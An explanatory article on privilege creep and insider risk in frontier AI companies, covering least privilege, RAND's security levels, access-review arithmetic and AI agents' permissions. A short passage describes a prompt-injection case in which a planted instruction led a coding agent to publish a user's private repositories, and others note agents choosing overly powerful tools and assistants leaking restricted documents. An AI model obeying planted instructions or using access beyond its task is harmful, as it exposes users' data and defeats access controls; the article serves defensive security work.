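# Privilege creep and insider risk in frontier AI companies

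## Insiders, permissions and what an AI company has to protect

Privilege creep is the build-up of access rights beyond what a person or program needs for current work. It occurs wherever people share computer systems and change jobs. Each unneeded right lets its holder, or anyone who takes over the holder's account, view, copy or alter more. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have more to lose from privilege creep than most companies because some of their most expensive products are files that a thief could use almost immediately.

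A hypothetical researcher joins the team that trains a company's largest model and gets permission to open the model's files. A year later the researcher moves to a team that writes tests, and then to one that works on a customer product. Each new manager requests the permissions the new job needs. Nobody asks to remove the old ones, because they don't interfere with anyone's work. The researcher can still open the first team's model files, but has no reason to and may well have forgotten about the access.

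### How access works

An account is the identity under which someone uses a computer system. Programs have accounts too, called service accounts. An entitlement is one permission on one account, such as the right to read a given folder. An account can have permission to read a file without permission to change it, or the reverse.

Large organizations usually grant entitlements in bulk, through roles and groups. A role is a bundle of entitlements that goes with a job, such as "training engineer", and a group is a list of accounts that share the same entitlements. A manager who adds a newcomer to a group gives that person everything the group can reach, including any access a colleague adds to the group later. This saves a lot of work, but the person who approves a request may not know all the access it grants.

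Administrators, whose accounts can change other accounts' permissions, make it hard to count who has access to anything. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder asked, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering that requires checking O'Hara's permissions on the file, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may change them, and so on up. The number of people who can open a model's files therefore includes everyone who could give themselves permission.

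The leftover permission in the example is standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, whether or not anyone uses it. A company can find leftover permissions through access reviews, in which a manager or system owner periodically confirms or removes each permission. It can also avoid creating them with just-in-time access, which a person requests for a stated purpose and which ends automatically after a set time.

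### Least privilege, need to know and separation of duties

Privilege creep is a departure from the rule of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer's 1974 version, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in lecture slides, was slightly narrower, covering every program but only the "privileged" users. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits damage, because an accident or error can reach no further than the permissions of whoever makes it. They added that when fewer programs have a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine after it is misused.

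The same paper gives a related principle that helps explain why the rule is hard to keep. Systems should refuse access by default and list the cases in which they allow it, because users quickly notice and report a mistaken refusal, but may not notice a mistaken permission in normal use. A researcher who can open a folder they don't need, for example, has little reason to report it.

Need to know is the rule that people should have access to information only if they are trusted and their work requires it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the military version as an instance of least privilege, and the two rules usually lead to the same decision. Need to know makes it clearer that a person can lose the justification for access while remaining just as trustworthy. For example, a researcher who changes teams no longer has a reason to open the old team's files from the day of the transfer.

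Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder described the idea as a lock with two keys, and gave as examples a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. If different people hold the keys, no single deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, recommends a version of this in its *Issue Brief* on basic security, generally called two-party authorization, in which two or more administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks. Privilege creep can unintentionally defeat this control. If an engineer moves from the team that proposes changes to the team that approves them and keeps the old permissions, that engineer's account can both propose a change and approve it.

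### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

An insider is anyone with authorized access, whether or not they are an employee. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes contractors, vendors and repair staff, as well as people who used to have access and people who only know an organization's secrets. Insiders do harm in different ways, and excess access makes each kind of harm worse.

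Malicious insiders cause harm intentionally, and CISA notes that many act on a grievance, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal. The grievance can arise years after a manager approved the person's access with good reason. An insider with leftover permissions does not have to break into anything to steal from the company, and the system will record the theft as ordinary use by an authorized account.

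Careless insiders do not intend harm. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accidents, such as sending a document to a mistyped address, and accepts that no organization can prevent every accident. A company can still limit the size of the loss. A lost laptop does more harm if its owner had access to three teams' files and had copied them onto it.

A compromised insider is someone whose access an outsider controls, usually through a stolen password or a deceptive message and sometimes through threats. CISA classifies clicking a deceptive link as an accident, whereas Security Magazine puts outsiders who take over legitimate accounts in a separate category from malice and negligence. The separate category is useful here because an intruder behaves differently from the account's owner and will look for the old permission that the researcher in the example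 has forgotten.

Malice, mistakes and stolen accounts can look identical to a defender. Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, said in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when legitimate credentials are in use, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" which of these lies behind an action. SailPoint sells software for managing access, so Booth has an interest in making this point, but it follows from how accounts work, because the system checks the credential and cannot detect the motive. Least privilege is therefore attractive, since it limits the damage without requiring anyone to guess who is dangerous.

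Trimming excess permissions does not stop someone whose job requires access to the model's files from misusing that access. Separation of duties helps when it requires two people to approve an action, but two colluding insiders can supply both approvals. CISA describes collusive cases in which one or more insiders work with an outside party.

### Weights, insights, evaluations and projects

How far access limits can help depends on what the company is trying to protect.

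Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief avoids that expense, along with any restrictions and monitoring the company applies to its customers. He still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure it had before training, but he may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The size of the files makes them easier to protect, because they run to terabytes and a copy in transit is large enough to notice or block. Many people use a model every day, but most of that use does not require the ability to read the full weights, so a company can also let staff work through an interface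 that resists copying. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to limit direct access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having nearly the opposite properties to model weights. An insight may fit into a few sentences, engineers across the company may need it to do their jobs, and it sits in code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories all at once. Participants in the study's workshop thought an idea as compact as the transformer, the design that underlies most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights provide one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can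 improve every later model, though only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. For privilege creep, the most important difference is that researchers still know what they learned from a file after losing access to it, so removing a permission late protects an insight much less than never granting it.

Evaluations are the tests a company runs to find out what a model can do and how it behaves, often before deciding whether to release it. They have to stay secret and unaltered. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has seen the answers before. If someone edits the questions, the scoring program or the recorded results, the score is worthless too. Saltzer and Schroeder treat unauthorized release and unauthorized modification as separate categories, and note that a saboteur can change information without seeing it.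 So a company needs to decide on read and write permissions for evaluations separately. A researcher who moves from the testing team to a model team and keeps write access can alter the scores of the model that the new team's reputation depends on.

Sensitive projects might include an unreleased model, an internal investigation or work for a government. Sometimes even the project's existence is secret, but traces of it can be scattered across calendars, chat channels and purchase orders, and a person with many small leftover permissions may be able to piece them together. The usual safeguard is compartmentalization, which divides information, people and systems into groups so that each person sees only a part.

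### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

To judge whether its protection is adequate, a company has to specify which attackers it needs to stop. AI security specialists do this with scales from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs them with security levels SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class with the same number.

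| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stop most opportunistic professional efforts |
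| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have far less | Up to $1 million; insiders have far less | SL3: likely stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stop most standard operations by such institutions |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: plausibly stop most of these operations |

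The scales rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to its conclusion): fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; six government security specialists; six people from the security industry; four independent AI experts with experience at frontier AI companies; and two specialists in insider threats. The study listed 38 routes to the weights, and the experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. RAND counted real progress towards the weights as success, even if it fell well short of getting them. It then placed each defensive measure at the lowest security level whose attackers had more than about a 20 percent chance of succeeding by the route it blocks, and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Most experts commented on fewer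 than half of the routes. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. The numbers are best read as informed opinions, with rather little input from specialists in insider threats.

Insiders are an odd fit on a scale of resources, because a disgruntled employee has no team and no million dollars but starts from a position inside the company. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though it concedes that the two defences only partly overlap. The scores for this class, OC3, describe whichever member is best at each attack, so a high score for finding unknown software flaws reflects the syndicate's ability and doesn't measure the employee's.

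An insider who works for a state belongs in a category above OC3. The experts gave OC3 attackers at most a 20 percent chance of getting their own candidate hired by the target company, compared with 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and more than 80 percent for OC5. They gave a syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding at bribery, but a state can support a recruited employee with tools and planning that SL3 is not meant to withstand.

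RAND left insiders out of SL2 and called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so SL3 is the first level at which a company can claim any protection from its own staff. Least privilege is already among the measures for SL1, so in RAND's scheme a company can adopt the rule and still be two levels short of a defence against insiders. To reach SL3, it must, among other things, authorize fewer people to access the weights and narrow the ways they can do so, which also hinders outsiders who pose as staff. Researchers who have transferred but kept their permission still count among the people authorized.

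The company can then say that an employee without a state's backing would probably fail to steal the weights. This claim does not cover an insider who tampers with a model or its test results, because RAND's study dealt only with theft and copying. It also does not cover research knowledge, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate set of levels.

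## How permissions come to exceed what a job needs

The researcher in the earlier example picked up excess access by changing teams twice. People also pick it up when they join a company, when they help out on a project for a few weeks, when something breaks at night and when an administrator edits a group they belong to. Each time, the reason to add access is more pressing than any reason to remove it. Their accounts can keep the excess access even after they leave.

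Excess access consists of the entitlements an account holds that its owner's current work doesn't require. It has to be measured item by item, because comparing totals can hide it. Someone who holds 50 entitlements and needs 50 may still have ten unnecessary ones and lack ten necessary ones. In *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (2008), the computer scientists Sinclair and Smith call holding unnecessary entitlements over-privileging and lacking necessary ones under-privileging. After many conversations with security staff in finance, health care and other industries, they believed that over-privileging was common and a significant source of insider threat.

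### From the first day to the last

A new employee needs many permissions in the first week, and hardly anyone can list them. The manager usually requests the same access that an existing team member has, because the two jobs look similar and the colleague gets the work done. Neither the manager nor the colleague knows which permissions matter, and finding out would take time from their own work. If the colleague has already served on three other teams, the new employee starts with the permissions left over from all three. Unneeded permissions can be passed on this way long after everyone who needed them has left.

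Ready-made bundles of permissions can also give people more access than their jobs need. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined installations of Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. In these installations, companies still managed more than 80 percent of access through large fixed profiles, although Salesforce recommends smaller sets of permissions. The profiles grow as companies add new ways of working.

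A person who changes teams often has a good reason to keep their old access for a while, perhaps to finish some work or help a successor. According to a trade-press definition of *privilege creep* from TechTarget, organizations rarely revoke that access afterwards. The new manager requests new permissions on the date of the move, but the handover usually has no set end date, and by the time it finishes the old manager has other things to do.

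When an employee changes jobs within an organization, the administrator who could remove their old access may never hear about it. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed access to files or buildings at two universities and three non-profit organizations, two of which did research. Six of them described personnel changes that should have altered someone's access but that nobody had told them about. The paper traces this to a division of labour. Managers know who should have access but usually can't see or change the settings, while the administrators who can change them don't know who has moved.

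Temporary work leaves permissions behind even more easily, because the person's official job never changes. In one large organization, a member of the finance group covered for someone on maternity leave in human resources, received full control of the human resources folders, and kept it after the cover ended. A new administrator had apparently granted the access directly to the employee's account, although company policy allowed grants only through groups. Because direct grants were not supposed to exist, nobody noticed this one until researchers ran a detection program on the file permissions.

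Administrators know that one-off arrangements are risky. Four of the administrators Bauer and colleagues interviewed tried to ban them. One, called Ralf in the study, complained that two colleagues who wanted a private folder could start "an administrative nightmare", partly because he found it hard to remember later that such exceptions existed. Another set an end date for temporary staff's access so that it expired automatically.

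When an engineer trying to repair a failed system in an emergency is denied access, an administrator has to fix the problem quickly, often without knowing clearly which missing permission is responsible. The surest fix is to grant far more access than the engineer needs. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) set out to test anecdotal reports that administrators often do this. In 38.1 percent of the real cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration, and many of these mistakes came from trial and error. Once the system works again, the engineer and the administrator both have reason to leave the settings alone.

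Some organizations use what Sinclair and Smith call break-glass access, which lets a user override a refusal after acknowledging that the step is significant and that someone will audit it. Others give up on refusals. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that they let every clinician who logs in see every patient's records, because a wrong refusal could cost a life. At an oil refinery, the rules required a password on the control room door, but the password was written on the door so that anyone could get in to shut things down in a fire.

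Groups can belong to other groups, so a person's access can grow without anyone granting it to them individually. Suppose a researcher belongs to a group for the evaluation team. An administrator adds that group to a larger one, "cluster users", so that the team can run tests on shared computers. Months later, someone else gives cluster users the right to read a storage area where the training team saves unfinished models. The researcher can now read those models. Neither administrator was thinking about the researcher, and the second may not have known that cluster users included the evaluation team. An account's effective permissions include everything it receives through such nested groups. Someone who checks a folder's access list will see the names of groups, and must look inside each one, and any groups within it, to find the people.

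Asking employees what access they have is not a reliable substitute for checking the records. Smetters and Good (2009) mined more than ten years of records from document-sharing systems in a corporate environment and found that users belonged to more access and email groups than earlier studies had measured by asking users, and that they rarely needed to change their access policies. A setting that someone chose for a project years ago is therefore probably still in place.

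When someone leaves, the administrator again depends on others to pass on the news. At one university in the study by Bauer and colleagues, the card system used the registrar's records to remove leavers' access to communal resources automatically, while departments remained responsible for their own rooms and files. Ralf had no automatic source of this information. He closed accounts as soon as he learned that their holders had gone, and then got complaints from departments that wanted replacements to keep using the old accounts. When a new person takes over an account, it keeps the first holder's permissions, and nobody can tell from its records who did what. A leaver can also be the listed owner of a folder, and then nobody may have clear authority to decide who should keep access to it.

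Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59 percent of the insiders were former employees and 43 percent still had authorized access when they attacked. These figures show that late removal of access has mattered in real attacks. They can't show how many people keep their access after leaving, because the study covers only those who attacked.

### Why nobody takes access away

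Saltzer and Schroeder noted that users report a mistaken refusal but overlook a mistaken permission. Missing access stops work at once, so a manager whose project is waiting will support a request for more. Excess access causes no trouble until someone misuses it, and most permissions are never misused. Administrators therefore have more reason to leave permissions in place than to remove them, since they will hear the same day if they remove one that was needed but will probably never hear about the unneeded ones they leave.

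Refusing access and leaving old permissions in place also harm different people. A refusal delays the employee by an afternoon and may make the manager miss a deadline. If a thief uses an old permission three years later, the company bears the loss, and the manager who forgot to cancel the permission may have left by then. Caution about access therefore burdens the people who would have to exercise it, even in a company whose leaders want it.

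Generous access is sometimes reasonable, because people who lack the access they need find ways round the rules. Sinclair and Smith collected many examples. Clinicians who wanted a second opinion copied medical images into PowerPoint and emailed them to outside colleagues, where the hospital could no longer monitor them. The head of information security at a large US corporation reportedly spent the first part of each day working round policies that his own group had introduced. These stories are second-hand, and Sinclair and Smith concede that solid data are hard to get because people who admit to breaking policy can face consequences, but the mechanism is plausible. If staff share passwords because the official route is too slow, cutting permissions too far can leave a company more exposed than before, in places that its access reviews don't cover.

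### Reviews and the level at which excess settles

Whether excess levels off or keeps growing depends on how much of it an organization finds and removes. Suppose that in each period g of a person's entitlements go stale, meaning that the person still holds them but no longer needs them. At the end of the period, a review removes a share c of all the stale entitlements, old and new alike. If E is the excess that remained after the last review, the excess after this one is

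(E + g)(1 − c).

The total stops changing when the review removes exactly as many entitlements as went stale during the period. At that point E = (E + g)(1 − c), and solving for E gives

E = g(1 − c)/c.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The person starts with no excess entitlements, twelve entitlements go stale every half-year, and a review takes place at the end of each.

| Share of stale entitlements that each review removes (c) | Excess after one year | Excess after five years | Level at which excess settles |
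|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 120 | None: it grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 17 | 43 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of stale entitlements leaves a sixteenth as many in place as one who catches 20 percent. Even at 80 percent, the person still holds three stale entitlements just after a review and 15 just before the next.

More frequent reviews also help if people do them with the same care. If six entitlements go stale each quarter and a quarterly review removes 20 percent of the total, the excess settles at 24 instead of 48. In practice, people may not review access as often as they are supposed to. One administrator in the study by Bauer and colleagues sent every responsible manager a monthly list of who had access. Two other interviewees, who regularly received such lists, checked them only once or twice a year, though they said they wanted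 to do it more often. They occasionally found people who should not have had access.

The single share c also hides the fact that reviewers don't miss entitlements at random, because some kinds never appear on their lists. Suppose that two of the 12 entitlements each half-year come through nested groups that the review doesn't show. A reviewer who removes all of the other ten will seem to have an excellent catch rate, but the person under review will hold 20 unseen stale entitlements after five years, and the number will keep rising. Copying a colleague's permissions to a newcomer makes things worse. If the colleague has 48 stale entitlements, the newcomer starts with 48 and, at c = 0.2, stays there.

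The formula also counts every entitlement equally. The right to read an unreleased model's weights matters more than a hundred rights to read old meeting notes, so a company could greatly reduce its total and still leave its most dangerous exposure in place.

### How much excess organizations have

Interview studies consistently find poor control of permissions but can't quantify it. In the dissertation *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) studied 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and health care and judged current practice "dysfunctional at best". This adds commercial firms to the evidence from Bauer and colleagues, who interviewed nobody at a for-profit company or a very large organization.

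Excess permissions are hard to count because a computer can list the permissions an account holds but has no record of which ones its owner needs. Researchers therefore have to measure a proxy for need, and their results depend heavily on which proxy they choose.

One way to detect privilege creep is to look for unusual permissions. The program that found the permission left over from the maternity cover compares each user's effective permissions with everyone else's and flags those that don't fit. Its developers tested it on five commercial file systems, alongside an auditor with more than ten years' experience who used only the operating system's ordinary tools. A second expert then judged every suspected case. In two of the systems, nobody found any privilege creep. In the other three, it made up between 0.02 and 6 percent of permissions. On average, the auditor found 55 percent of the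 confirmed cases and the program found 98 percent. An earlier version of the program, which read the permission lists on folders without working out everyone's effective permissions, found 60 percent.

Those percentages leave out any case that everybody missed. The method can also miss widespread creep, because leftover access looks normal when a whole team has it. When the developers planted cases in artificial file systems, the share that the program missed rose with the number of affected users, reaching 40 percent when there were ten. The low totals are therefore best read as a count of odd exceptions, and they are weak evidence about companies where nearly everyone has too much access.

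Researchers can estimate need more directly for programs than for people. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers 789 serverless applications, which are small programs that run on a cloud provider's computers when some event triggers them. An analysis tool estimated which permissions each application needed, based on how its functions interact. By that estimate, the applications needed 1,896 of the 538,390 permissions developers had granted them, or an average of 2.4 out of about 683 per application.

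Much of that gap comes from wildcards, which developers use to grant every operation that matches a pattern instead of listing the ones the program uses. The tool could have removed 98.69 percent of permissions in applications with wildcards, compared with 61.78 percent in those without. The median application, a better guide to the typical case, had nine permissions and needed one. The excess was smaller when developers set permissions function by function. The tool could have removed about 41 percent of permissions in the 52 applications that did this, compared with about 74 percent in the applications that had a single set for all their functions, which were the majority.

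Little of this excess needs to have built up slowly through privilege creep, because a developer who types a wildcard creates it on the first day. The figures also depend on how accurately the tool identified the permissions each application needs. If it missed an operation that an application rarely performs, it would have counted a needed permission as excess.

The largest dataset on people's permissions comes from Oso, which sells access-control software. Oso and the data-security company Cyera examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million people, whom Oso describes as "end users across production applications". Over 90 days, they used 4 percent of those permissions. In most applications, only four workers in 100 took any action, so much of the unused access probably belonged to people who didn't need the application that quarter. Workers who did act still left 83 percent of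 their permissions unused.

Both companies profit if customers find these numbers alarming. Oso acknowledges that the companies in the sample already pay for tools to manage access and data risk. Such companies may well control access better than average, so the figure for companies in general could be worse. But some may have bought the tools because they already had a problem.

A job may require permissions that are rarely used. An engineer may need permission to restore the company's systems after a disaster but go years without using it, and an accountant may need some records only at the end of the year. A 90-day window would count both permissions as idle. A measure based on use would also wrongly count access as justified when a researcher still reads a former team's documents out of curiosity.

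People can't always tell which permissions they need, even when asked. Administrators in one organization showed users a list of their entitlements and offered them an incentive to give up the unnecessary ones. Some gave up as many as half. On the day the changes took effect, users couldn't reach data they needed for their jobs. A company that automatically removed all permissions its staff had not used for 90 days would probably have the same problem on a larger scale.

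The way Oso counts use also matters for research companies, because a permission used every day can still give access to far more data than its holder needs. Oso counts permission to read documents as fully used once someone opens one document, whether the permission covers one document or 1,000. It therefore reports separately that workers touched only 9 percent of the sensitive data they could reach.

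### What is different about AI research

None of these measurements comes from a frontier AI company, but the same processes operate there, and some features of AI research probably make them stronger.

Researchers change projects often, which raises g, the number of entitlements that go stale each half-year. If g doubles and reviews stay the same, the excess settles at twice its previous level. Frequent project changes probably lower c as well. Sinclair and Smith describe a fictional company, based on practitioners' accounts, in which employees work for several projects and supervisors during a year. No single supervisor there knows everything an employee needs, so nobody is well placed to confirm or remove the employee's permissions. Fast hiring adds newcomers whose managers copy an existing account, and many of those managers are new themselves.

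AI companies train and test models on clusters, large sets of connected computers that many teams share because the machines are too expensive to leave idle. Programs on a cluster usually read from common storage. Denying a program access to one file can halt a job running on thousands of processors, so the pressure to grant broad access is especially strong. A team that grants access to a whole storage area for one job may have no reason to revoke it when the job ends.

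Model files can spread to more people without anyone changing permissions. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights, so that training can resume after a failure and researchers can test the model at different stages. Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint into a project folder for an experiment. The copy will often take on the new folder's permissions, so everyone on the project can read the weights, even those without access to the original. Reviewing the original folder's permissions will not reveal this, and removing the researcher's access to that folder will not affect the copy. To know who can read a set of weights, a company has to find all the copies and check the permissions on each.

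Open chat channels pose a similar problem for research knowledge. Anyone in the company can join one, and on most systems new members can read old messages. Someone who joins the company today may be able to read years of discussion about training methods without asking anyone, and removing their access later would not erase the algorithmic insights they had learned.

Code is often the most widely shared material. Many technology companies keep most of their code in a monorepo, a single repository for many projects, because this makes it easier to work across projects. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, read permission applies to a whole repository, so an account that can read one directory can read them all. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a company can require a particular team to approve changes to its part of the code, but this doesn't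 limit who can see it.

An access review will not reveal this kind of excess. The monorepo appears on the reviewer's list as one entitlement, and a researcher who needs any part of it needs that entitlement, so the reviewer is right to confirm it. The researcher has no excess permissions when they are counted item by item, but can still read the code of every other project in the repository. This broad access comes from a decision about where to store code, so managing individual permissions more carefully will not reduce it. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that monorepos are not dangerous in themselves, but that code with different security needs may belong in separate repositories.

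Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared repository, and that anyone there with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

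Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, described the same incentive across the industry, writing of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". This is the usual tradeoff between the delays caused by missing access and the risks created by excess access, with much more at stake on both sides. Even a day's delay looks harmful to a company in a close race, and the theft of a training method might make it lose.

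OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to another account in AsiaOne, from one person familiar with the matter, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

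The company's reply narrows the complaint but doesn't contradict it. If the reply is accurate, someone who could read the whole monorepo still couldn't steal a working model from it, which substantially limits the damage. But the company said that "much" of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere, so it is unclear how much is not, and ordinary code can reveal research methods and plans even when the weights are out of reach. The sources were anonymous, and some of what they described is in the past.

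The monorepo's size and complexity may once have offered some protection by making it hard for a thief to find anything valuable. AI agents can now search that much material, so read access exposes more than it did when a person had to do the reading.

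## Permissions held by AI agents and service accounts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running code or sending messages, to reach a goal someone has set. It needs permissions to search a company's code or documents. Simpler programs, such as nightly backups and training jobs, also need permissions. All of these programs can accumulate more access than they need, and companies tend to watch their permissions less closely than those of staff.

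### How a program gets access

A program usually logs in through a service account, using a key or a token, a string of characters that the receiving system accepts in place of a password. Keys often work until someone cancels them, while many tokens expire within hours. Both work for anyone who has a copy, so if a developer pastes a key into a shared script, everyone who can read the script can use the account.

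An agent can have its own account or act with the permissions of the person who starts it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that in both cases someone sets the agent's authority in advance, and the model that plans the agent's actions can't see how much authority the agent has.

An AI agent that inherits a person's permissions can use access that the person has forgotten. For example, if a researcher has changed teams twice and still has access to the first team's model files, an agent they start can find those files in an ordinary search.

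Even someone with no excess permissions can give an agent too much access. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository its user can reach. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools on all of the repositories, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Researchers at Invariant Labs reported in 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead such an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which that token would not allow because it requires permission to change code.

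Developers are tempted to give agents broad access at the start, because agents are useful largely for tasks that nobody has planned in detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the finer limits that agents need. For an agent that sends email, a company has to decide whether the agent can see the email tool, whether the current step requires it, which recipients the agent may write to and how much of the mailbox to show the model. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the company also has to limit the second agent's access to what that part requires.

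In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was still asking for advice on basic questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle agents that act on a person's behalf. The NIST centre in charge has since released a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

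### Why programs collect excess faster than people

A job change or departure gives a company occasion to review an employee's access, but service accounts have no equivalent event. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), service accounts, keys, tokens and agents outnumber people many times over, and companies create them outside the process that tracks staff who join, move and leave. Developers embed the keys in code and grant standing access, which nobody certifies afterwards. An account can still have access to the customer database after its project ends. If nobody reviews that account, it accumulates unneeded permissions for as long as people keep adding them.

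Sharing keys between programs increases excess permissions and makes them harder to remove. If six programs use one key, the account behind it needs every permission that any of them needs, so each program also has the access of the other five. When one program shuts down, an administrator can't safely remove its permissions without knowing whether the others use them, and the access records may show only which key was used, not which program used it. Cancelling the key could stop a forgotten program that still depends on it.

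The available figures show a large excess of permissions but not how fast it grew. Parkinson and colleagues cite Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), who found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more privileges than they needed. They also cite an analysis Microsoft reported in 2023, in which accounts on several cloud services used 1 percent of their permissions. Microsoft sells tools for managing access, and an unused permission may still be necessary. As with the serverless applications, much of the excess may have been granted at the start. Nobody has directly compared how fast programs and people accumulate excess permissions, so the argument that programs do so faster rests on the missing reviews and the shared keys.

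Agents also tend to use more access than a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases. Asking a person to approve each step may not help much. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading the prompts.

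A company can watch for misuse by learning what each account normally does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for research knowledge, and they recommend this monitoring for both staff and service accounts at the third level, the first that addresses insiders. It should work well for a backup program that copies the same folders every night. An agent that fixes code in the morning and analyses experiments in the afternoon has a much less regular pattern, so unusual access is harder to recognize.

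Reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time can also miss what the agent is able to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. An agent may also influence other agents that have permissions it lacks. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara applies here too, and is harder to answer because a written request to another agent may be enough to extend someone's reach.

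### Internal assistants as a way around access limits

Many companies give staff an assistant that answers questions from internal documents and code. It needs access to much of this material to be useful to everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a tool can reveal compartmentalized information because it has broader permissions than any individual user. This can happen by accident, or because an attacker has tampered with the assistant.

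Suppose a researcher on the evaluation team asks the assistant how the training team chose the data for an unreleased model. The answer is in a design document that only the training team may open. The assistant searches the document store under its own service account, which has permission to read the document. The store returns the relevant passage, and the assistant summarizes it for the researcher. The store has enforced its permissions correctly, and its records show an authorized account reading a file, but the researcher has learned what the document says without opening it.

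To check the asker's permissions, the assistant sends the researcher's identity with the search, and the store leaves out any passage the researcher couldn't open directly. The assistant can then answer only from what remains, or explain that the researcher lacks access. This check has to happen before the text reaches the model. Instructing the model to keep a passage secret is a much weaker safeguard, because a cleverly worded question may get round the instruction.

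In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its wider authority on someone else's behalf. The same problem arises when an agent with few permissions asks a more powerful one for help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a proposal by Ji and colleagues to enforce limits on communication between agents instead of relying on instructions in each agent's prompt.

OpenAI has an internal assistant that helps staff analyse company data and checks the permissions of the person asking. The company's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes the assistant's access as "strictly pass-through", so users can query only the tables they already have permission to read. If a user lacks access, the assistant reports this or turns to other data the user may see. It also draws on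 Slack messages and documents. OpenAI stores these with their permissions, and a retrieval service controls access to them when someone asks a question.

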